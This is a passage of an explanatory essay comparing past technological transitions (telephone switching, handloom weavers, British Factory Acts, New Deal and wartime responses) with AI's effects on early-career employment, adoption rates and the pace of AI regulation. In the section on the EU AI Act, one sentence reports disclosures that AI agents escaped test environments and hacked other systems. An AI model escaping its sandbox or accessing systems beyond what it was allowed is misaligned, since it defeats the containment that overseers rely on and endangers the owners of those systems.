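Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages fell as a result. Most of the extra secretaries went to industries that had not employed any before, so employers seem to have found new work for these women, who had become easier to hire.

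This evidence about later cohorts is encouraging, but it has limits. The estimates are so imprecise that they only just rule out, at about the 10% significance level, a rise in unemployment as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when few employers were looking for new ways to use workers. Finally, mechanical switches automated only one job. A woman who could not become an operator in 1930 could still become a typist, because no machine was taking over typing at the same time.

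New jobs often appear in new firms, which is one reason the people who lose work tend not to be the ones who gain it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, traced this pattern during the spread of computers. From 1982 to 1998, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms shed about a million more than they created. By 1998, firms that started hiring in 1978 or later employed 42% of all workers on company payrolls. In the industries most exposed to automation, employment at the older firms fell behind by the early 1980s. New firms in those industries seem to have made up some of the loss later, though the evidence for this is weak.

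### The handloom weavers and British wages

Handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century had a much longer decline than the telephone operators. Weaving was easy to learn, and many people took it up while cheap machine-made yarn kept weavers busy. Weekly earnings then fell from more than 20 shillings in the best years at the start of the century to around 6 shillings in the 1830s.

Handloom weavers' earnings first fell mainly because there were too many weavers, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars added to their number by releasing soldiers and sailors. The power loom played a smaller part at first, since Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, when earnings had already dropped steeply. The number of power looms then grew to about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, which ended any chance that earnings would recover.

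The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that the British cotton industry employed 240,000 handloom weavers in 1830, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850. If nobody had entered the trade after 1830 and everyone had worked a full 40-year career, 180,000 would have remained in 1840 and 120,000 in 1850. Many weavers therefore left the trade early, probably more than the figures suggest, since some young people were still learning it. But a good number stayed for decades at very low pay. Families often adjusted, in a sense, through their children, who went to work in the mills while the older weavers kept their looms.

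British workers as a whole also waited a long time for higher wages. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" in a 2009 paper, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income. Owners reinvested much of the profit, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for each worker.

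Sixty years is longer than a working life. A weaver or labourer who started work in 1790 would have seen little of the improvement, and the people who gained most were born later.

Economists disagree about the size and cause of the pause. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would mean there was little or no pause after 1820. Charles Feinstein's more pessimistic figures, published in 1998, largely displaced theirs. He concluded that the standard of living of an average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later produced a price index that implied faster wage growth, but Allen criticised it and defended a result close to Feinstein's.

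In 2020, Crafts objected to Allen's explanation. He found that wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, the comparison that matters to employers, and that labour's share of national income changed little. Living standards depend on the prices of what workers buy, and they rose more slowly. Workers spent much of their pay on food and housing, which did not get cheaper the way cotton cloth did. In Crafts's view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

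If he is right, the pause is poor evidence that a powerful labour-saving technology must hold wages down for generations, because the technology of the time was not yet very powerful. The pause still shows that most workers can go decades without a clear improvement while their country industrialises, and Allen, Feinstein and Crafts largely agree on this.

### Do societies adapt because the young do?

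Optimists about new technology often argue that each generation treats what it grew up with as normal. The novelist Douglas Adams joked that whatever exists when you are born is ordinary, whatever appears before you turn 35 is exciting and might give you a career, and anything later is against the natural order. On this view, discomfort with each new technology will disappear as the people who felt it die, so a society can simply wait instead of persuading its older members.

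The computer episode fits this argument fairly well, and so do the women who became typists instead of telephone operators. But in both cases, young people had time to prepare for the new jobs, and those jobs still existed when they entered the workforce.

The usual objection is that generational replacement cannot work if technology changes faster than generations do. Suppose again that only entrants learn, but that their skills go out of date after s years. The share of workers with up-to-date skills can then never exceed s/40. If skills lasted ten years, at least three quarters of the workforce would always be behind, and if they lasted two years, at least 95% would be. Waiting longer does not help, because each new generation falls behind in turn. Someone who entered work at 22 with the latest training would be out of date at 32, before reaching Adams's age limit.

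The reply has merit, but rapid progress in a technology does not always make skills obsolete quickly. Someone who can describe a task clearly and check the result can use this year's AI model in much the same way as last year's. Chatbots also take instructions in ordinary language, which should make them easier for a 50-year-old to learn than a computer was in 1980. If so, AI may have low skill specificity for many users, and the transition may look more like manufacturing in 1900. But if AI takes over the tasks that made someone's experience valuable, knowing how to use it will offer little protection. Adão and colleagues leave open which of their two episodes AI will resemble.

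Science offers a test of whether older people hold change back. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared what happened in their narrow fields after their deaths with what happened in similar fields whose leading figures had survived.

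After a scientist died, the number of papers in the field by former collaborators fell by 20.7%. The number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%, which made up for the loss within five years. Non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine increased by about 38%, while those in the least-cited quarter did not increase. The additional papers dealt with the field's central topics but mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

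This is good evidence that prominent people can hold back new approaches just by being there. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of funding or journals to keep others out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. But the newcomers came mainly from other fields, so the results do not show that youth made the difference. Earlier studies that directly tested Planck's claim found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

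Fewer outsiders also entered a field after a scientist's death when the scientist's close collaborators controlled access to grants or journals. So part of what looks like generational change may be a change in who holds which positions, and organisations can make that change in much less than a generation if they want to. For example, a company can let newcomers run a project built around AI without waiting for its senior managers to retire.

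### AI and the first job

Cohort replacement also requires that young people can get a first job. AI might weaken this process by taking over drafting, looking things up and writing simple code, which many beginners are paid to do while they learn. Earlier technologies sometimes removed entry-level jobs too, such as telephone operator, but the young people who came next could start in other jobs.

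The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen's 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records covering millions of American workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports its main result: employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI fell by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers after the technology came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was more stable. The decline is relative, so it does not mean that 13% of these young workers lost their jobs. A later analysis cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts the gap for young workers at 19%, though it too found no widespread displacement.

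For 1900 and 1980, Adão and colleagues treated occupations as exposed if a new technology was likely to raise demand for workers in them. Studies of AI instead usually rank exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform, which could raise or lower demand for workers. The falling number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs therefore does not contradict the historical pattern of young workers leading the move into growing occupations, because they may be finding less work in shrinking ones.

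Other researchers have found similar declines. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies from the United States and Sweden that report falling employment or hiring of young workers in exposed occupations. It also cites a study of 110 economies in which online job advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed hiring, particularly of juniors.

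The timing suggests that AI is not the only reason the job market weakened for workers in AI-exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses data on unemployment insurance and online career profiles to argue that this began before the chatbot's release in November 2022. Other possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates that year and the end of a hiring spree at technology companies. Remote work may also have contributed, since many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites research in which the apparent effect of AI became considerably weaker once researchers accounted for remote work. It also cites other 2026 studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment.

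None of these explanations easily accounts for a gap that keeps widening years after the hiring spree ended. But they make it likely that some of the 13% decline would have happened without AI.

### A null result from Denmark

The most careful evidence against large effects is Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and accounting, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers were encouraging chatbot use by then, yet the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time. Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, so labour law is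 unlikely to explain the result.

Their data end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own, but more recent national figures also show no clear effect on jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Danish and American studies that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs created and lost in American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries that were more and less exposed to language models.

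These results need not conflict with a real decline in employment among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment falls by only about 1%. A study of all workers could easily miss a change that small, and a study that followed existing workers would be even less likely to detect it, because its data would not include people who were never hired.

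In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published a report on missing white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives its main figures. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came from firms not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

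White-collar employment could fall by 700,000 in three and a half years without firms dismissing anyone. With 40-year careers, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, which comes to roughly 2.9 million white-collar workers over that period. Employment would fall by 700,000 if firms hired replacements for only about three in four of them.

The number of "missing" jobs depends on the trend line, however, and a pre-pandemic trend may be a poor guide to 2026. According to the report itself, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Its figures on entry-level jobs are also less dramatic than the headline. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed.

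### If fewer people start

Even a moderate fall in hiring would have delayed effects if it lasted. If an occupation hired 13% fewer beginners than usual every year for a decade, it would end up with about 13% fewer workers with up to ten years' experience, unless others switched into it later. Firms would notice the shortage only when they needed those workers to check the AI's work or replace retiring staff. Each firm also has little reason to prevent the shortage, because training a junior costs money now and a competitor may hire that person once trained.

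AI could also make beginners more useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* describes a study of customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity most for novices and less skilled workers, apparently by passing on the best agents' methods. If workers need fewer years of experience to reach the same skill, firms might hire smaller teams of juniors, or they might keep the teams and take on more work. The studies of young workers suggest that some American firms have hired smaller teams, but they do not settle whether AI is the reason.

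The effect on workers depends heavily on how suddenly the change comes. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI makes existing work cheaper at once, while new products and the firms that sell them take time to develop. If the full efficiency gain arrives at once, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, because firms selling new products have time to hire workers as old jobs disappear. That reason applies beyond the model, although the sizes of the declines depend on its assumptions.

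The model's slow version also predicts no visible pattern in the job statistics so far. Esposito and Zhang point out that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Recent studies they cite have found 10 to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help founders with their early tasks. Many of these businesses have not hired anyone yet, so it is too early to know whether they will provide first jobs for people established firms are not hiring.

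## Whether laws and institutions can keep up with rapid change

How workers come through a technological transition depends partly on laws and public institutions, such as limits on working hours, schools and unemployment insurance. Many people worry that AI will change too quickly for these to adapt. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. New technology creates a need for new rules.
2. Institutions respond at a roughly fixed pace.
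3. So the faster technology changes, the further the rules fall behind.
4. If they fall far enough behind, serious harm follows.

The faster a technology spreads, the more its use grows while a law is being prepared. If use doubles every D years and a law takes L years to prepare, use grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the law applies. British steam power doubled roughly every 13 years between 1800 and 1830, so it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 during the preparation of a law that took ten years. If it had doubled every year, it would have grown about a thousandfold in that time.

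The first two premises are less certain than the arithmetic. Some rules don't need to change as a technology grows. For example, a ban on employing children under nine works much the same way in a mill with a thousand spindles as in one with a hundred thousand. Institutions have also responded at very different speeds.

### Where the argument comes from

The sociologist William Ogburn named the problem "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He thought that machines, buildings and other material things usually change first, and that the customs and laws for dealing with them change later. His main example was accidents at work. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent. This worked tolerably while people used hand tools and accidents were few, but it worked badly in factories, particularly because employers could escape liability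 if a fellow worker had caused the accident.

The remedy was workers' compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the United States needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870, and at the accident rates of the 1910s about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. Most industrial states did not have compensation laws until about 1915, roughly half a century after they were needed.

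But the same history suggests that laws do not adapt at a fixed pace. Germany had a workers' compensation law in 1884. No American state had one in force before 1910, yet 40 states did by 1920. Ogburn attributed such delays partly to slow procedures, such as state legislatures that met only every two years. He also attributed them to unequal power, since industrial workers needed the change but richer people expected to pay for it.

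Any such measurement depends on judging when the law should have changed, as Ogburn partly acknowledged. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the idea of cultural lag as subjective, but it stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects it altogether, partly because it presumes that the parts of a culture normally fit together. These objections weaken the fifty-year figure more than the basic observation that a great many people were hurt at work before the law offered most of them any help.

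The economic historian Karl Polanyi wrote in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction," and that the rate of change had to be compared with the rate at which people could adjust. He discussed enclosure in Tudor England, when landowners turned shared farmland into private sheep pasture and drove out many of the people who had lived on it. The Crown passed law after law against enclosure, and landowners evaded them, sometimes by ploughing a single furrow across a field so that it still counted as farmland. Historians tended to call the laws a failure, but Polanyi argued that they had slowed enclosure down, which gave people who had lost their land time to find another living.

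Polanyi's claim about the Tudors is hard to test because we can't observe how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws. Still, the four-step argument leaves out his general point that governments can sometimes slow the change as well as speed up their response.

In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler applied the worry to individuals. He argued that people can absorb only so much change in a given time before they become disoriented or ill, and he drew on medical research that linked illness to the number of recent upheavals in a person's life. Even if he was right, we cannot infer from this how much technological change is too much, because getting a new phone is not an upheaval in the way that getting divorced or losing a job is.

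David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it as a conflict between knowledge and control. While a technology is new, nobody knows its harmful effects well enough to regulate it properly. The effects become clear only once it is widely used, and by then businesses depend on it, people have formed habits around it, and changing it is expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with his work.

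In the early twenty-first century, legal scholars began writing about the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind technology. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, calls Collingridge's idea "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on its social causes. But the two problems need different remedies. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to forbid. Faster change worsens the dilemma by leaving less time before a technology becomes entrenched, but eases it by making the harms appear sooner.

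### The British Factory Acts

British factory law is a good test of the argument because people recognised the problem early and Parliament tried repeatedly to solve it. In 1784 a fever struck cotton mills in Radcliffe, near Manchester, as Hutchins and Harrison recount in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911). Local doctors could not find its origin, but they thought crowding and children's long hours had helped it spread. The county's magistrates resolved to stop parishes from apprenticing poor children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 the doctors proposed national legislation.

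The table summarises the main laws that followed, with some details from the history site The Peel Web.

| Year | Who was covered | Main limits | Who enforced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in textile mills | 12 hours a day, no night work | Visitors chosen by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under age 9, 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates |
| 1831 | Young people in cotton mills | 12 hours a day under 18, no night work under 21 | Magistrates |
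| 1833 | Children and young people in most textile mills | No work under 9 (except in silk mills), 9 hours a day under 13, 12 hours a day and no night work under 18 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | As in 1833, and women | 6½ hours a day under 13, 12 hours for women and those aged 13 to 18, but minimum age lowered to 8 | Inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13 to 18 in textile mills | 10 hours a day | Inspectors |

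Changes in technology made the 1802 Act partly outdated. Its limits on working hours protected only apprentices, many of them poor children whom parishes had sent to remote riverside mills. As mill owners switched to steam, they built in towns, where they could hire local children without housing and feeding them. Magistrates who visited the mills found more and more of these "free" children, whose hours they had no power to limit.

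Enforcement was also poor. Innes notes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first but later appointed fewer. The visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer mill owners registered as the Act required. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few owners who kept registering.

The 1819 Act began in 1815 as a much stronger proposal by Robert Owen, a manufacturer who had already shortened hours at his own mill. He wanted to ban work under the age of ten, limit everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day, cover all textile mills and appoint paid inspectors. A parliamentary committee spent two sessions on whether working 14 or 15 hours a day in hot, dusty rooms harmed young children. The Act that passed covered only cotton mills, set weaker limits and left enforcement to magistrates, who could inspect a mill only after two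 witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law. Workers who gave evidence risked dismissal. By 1825 there had been only two prosecutions.

According to the *Factories Act 1833*, mill owners had evaded the earlier laws, partly because no officers were specifically charged with enforcing them. The Act's new inspectors could enter a working mill at any hour, question people under oath and try offences themselves. They could also make binding rules to carry out the Act, so some details no longer had to wait for Parliament. Because they worked for the central government, they did not depend on the mill owners who dominated their districts.

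The number of children working in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the following years, according to figures from the economic historian Clark Nardinelli cited in *Factory Acts*, a university web page. Their share fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. Some of this drop may reflect misstated ages rather than fewer children working. England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to judge a child's age from strength and appearance, and parents who needed the wages had a reason to present an 11-year-old as 13.

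The new system had obvious weaknesses. Four inspectors had to cover about 4,000 mills, so an inspector who visited one every working day would have needed more than three years to get through his share. The Act barred their assistants from the rooms where manufacturing took place. Magistrates, some of them mill owners, often reduced the fines so far that breaking the law was cheaper than obeying it.

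Parliament learned much of this from the inspectors' reports, and a committee questioned them at length in 1840 before the next major Act. Earlier lawmakers had relied largely on witnesses with a stake in the outcome. The inspectors therefore helped with Collingridge's knowledge problem as well as with enforcement, and the information they provided may have mattered more in the long run than their visits to mills.

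### Slowness and resistance

Britain appointed paid inspectors 49 years after the Radcliffe fever, and took another 14 years to limit the working day to ten hours for women and young people. These decades overlapped with Engels' pause, so the same generations waited for both better wages and better laws. Parliament could have worked out what to do sooner. Owen had proposed paid inspectors 18 years before it created them, and once the government decided to act in 1833, a commission toured the textile districts and reported, and Parliament passed the Act, all within the year.

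Much of the delay came from resistance by people who profited from long hours. Manufacturers argued that regulation would drive the trade abroad and leave the workers destitute. Some doctors who testified before the House of Lords avoided the questions so strenuously that Hutchins and Harrison suspect the mill owners had bribed them. In 1831, Scottish members of Parliament and woollen manufacturers from the west of England succeeded in limiting a bill to cotton mills, though its sponsor had wanted it to cover wool and silk too. Most of the workers could not vote, though they could hold meetings and sign petitions.

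Some manufacturers, however, recommended factory inspectors in 1833, apparently because they wanted their competitors to keep the same hours they did. Many adult workers campaigned to limit children's hours in the hope of shortening their own, since a mill could not easily run without its children. Parliament was reluctant to limit the hours of grown men, who were supposedly free to bargain with their employers.

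Some of the delay happened because Britain had hardly any precedent for a national inspectorate, and officials had to learn how to run one. Kishtainy points out that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century. A modern government that wants to inspect an industry can usually start with an existing agency, trained staff and some reliable statistics.

If resistance causes most of a delay, faster technology won't necessarily make the delay longer, but it lets more harm accumulate each year. It may also strengthen the resistance, because a fast-growing industry has more money to spend on lobbying before the public notices a problem.

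### When governments moved quickly

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, a banking panic had closed banks across the United States. Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, and banks began to reopen four days later. Another early New Deal programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, became law at the end of March. By July it had put roughly 250,000 young men to work in forests and parks.

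During the Second World War, American manufacturers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The country built around 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. In July 1943, the government also began having employers deduct income tax from wages, which made it practical to tax tens of millions of people who had never paid it before.

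Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine against it that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

These cases suggest that institutions do not adapt at a fixed pace. In each case, nearly everyone could see the danger and most people shared the goal. Much of the preparation was also complete. Officials from the previous administration had drafted much of the banking bill, and the vaccine developers built on years of research into related viruses and messenger RNA. American law already allowed emergency authorisation of medicines.

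Governments also paid the companies that had to change. War contracts typically covered a manufacturer's costs and added a profit, and in 2020 governments ordered vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Many of the doses could have gone to waste, but that would have cost far less than a longer pandemic. Mill owners received nothing comparable for complying with factory reform.

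Even an emergency doesn't speed everything up. In early 2020, American health officials sent out faulty Covid tests, and until the end of February most other laboratories could not use their own tests without prior approval. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, but regular monthly pensions did not begin until 1940, because the government first had to register millions of workers and build up records of their wages.

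Haste can also produce bad policy. The Supreme Court struck down a central New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, less than two years after Congress passed it. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. The United States apologised for the internment in 1988.

Wars and epidemics are obvious emergencies, but many of the changes people expect from AI would not be. If firms gradually hire fewer beginners, no single day marks the start of an emergency, and people can argue for years about the cause. A sudden AI disaster might produce a response as fast as the one in 1942, though perhaps not a better one. The quality of that response would depend heavily on preparation.

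### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest recent version of the worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

They begin with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that each year AI companies can run models of a given ability about ten times as efficiently, on about 2.5 times as much computing power, so the total work that AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. Human effort growing at 4% a year takes a century to increase fiftyfold, whereas AI effort growing 25-fold a year would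 take about 15 months.

A fiftyfold increase in effort would not produce fifty times as many discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect present trends to continue unchanged. They think efficiency gains and larger training runs together could still improve training about fivefold a year, compared with tenfold or more at present, which would add up to about ten-million-fold over a decade. In a post introducing the paper, they say their conclusion holds even if computing power soon stops growing and AI does not speed up its own development. That conclusion does require AI that can meaningfully replace human researchers. They expect uneven progress, fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where researchers have to wait for experiments.

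To show what rapid change could mean for institutions, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course.

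The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people do not. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same history would happen in less time. They compare the asymmetric case to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions that run on fixed schedules would have the same problem. If technology advanced at ten times the usual speed, a legislature that met every two years would face twenty years' worth of new technology each time, and a four-year presidential term would span forty years' worth.

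One reply to the concern that institutions will fall behind is that slow institutions also slow adoption. If a regulator must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, a surge in discoveries means more drugs waiting for approval, not more untested drugs on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on this when they predict that AI will spread slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous. The reply is strong for medicine and aviation, where the law requires permission first, but much weaker where people can act without permission, as when someone uses a new model to break into computer systems or a company uses one internally to do research. Waiting for approval also does harm if some of the delayed drugs would have saved lives.

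Another reply is that AI could also help officials draft rules, review public comments and look for loopholes. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, and they want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using AI long before they need it. But they think good decisions will still depend on how fast people think and on institutional schedules. This seems right for decisions that need consent. An AI system could have drafted the 1833 Act quickly, for example, but the mill owners would still have opposed it.

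Their advice could also be useful even if their forecast of technological progress is wrong. They recommend working early on questions such as who controls advanced AI, because some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will come out ahead. Having plans ready saves time when little is available, as it did with the banking bill of 1933.

### How quickly AI law has moved

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that now power chatbots. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added such rules before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission gained the power to inspect these models and fine their makers only on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.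 In the more than five years between the proposal and that date, the length of task that AI can handle would grow about 900-fold at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Dozens of large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause, so the delay reflects both slow preparation and industry resistance, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

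The Act may also have a gap like the one in the 1802 law. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond its reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act covers the models companies sell but not the tests in which these incidents happened.

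The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by 4 December. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This resembles Polanyi's idea, since it would slow the change instead of speeding up the law. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days, the faster rate that METR estimated for recent models, it would grow about 18-fold in that time.

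International law has been slower still. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The main obstacle was powerful countries' reluctance to give up weapons they might need against each other, since 13 years is ample time to write a treaty.

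A much smaller institution, the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, adapted within a year. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so the conference introduced experimental rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, each paper must come with a video of an author explaining it, and submissions are public. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for previous editions. But the rules may still help reviewers find out which authors understand their own results.

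STOC had big advantages over a government. A small committee could make the decision, the conference meets every year, and the organisers can drop a rule that fails. No powerful industry stood to lose money. AI had also changed mathematics and computer science especially quickly, so at least in this case the institution under the most pressure could also respond quickly.

Governments can copy some of this flexibility. The inspectors of 1833 could write detailed rules without waiting for a new Act, and many modern regulators can too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or evidence that AI has automated more than half of AI research. They warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late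 2020s. Agreeing on the signs early means having some of the political argument when delay does less harm, although those who stand to lose can still dispute whether the signs have appeared.

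## How fast AI has spread and what it has changed so far

Published estimates of AI adoption vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compared three good American surveys from late 2025. They found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI somewhere.

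### What the surveys count

The longest official series on business use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets roughly 20,000 answers. In September 2023 it began asking whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes, and by October 2025 about 10% did.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that a firm using AI only to draft emails was supposed to answer no to the Bureau's earlier question about AI use. In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about use in any business function, and the share of firms answering yes jumped to about 17% because of the new wording rather than growth in AI use. Under the broader question, the share rose to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's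 AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census results.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that, because of an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

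Short-term changes in the Census figures can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the figures that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI. Willison updated the chart a year later, and the apparent decline had not lasted. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

The best series on individual workers is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. They ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share who said yes rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Among managers, it rose from 50% to 72% in the last year. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), shows personal use rising from 46% to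 55% of working-age adults over the same year. The polling company Gallup found a somewhat higher figure for use at work, 52%, as reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

Payment records offer a check on survey answers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the data come from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, and cover only firms in its own records, as the investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. He also describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

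| Who collected the figure | What it counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | Workers who use AI in their job | 52% | Second quarter of 2026 |
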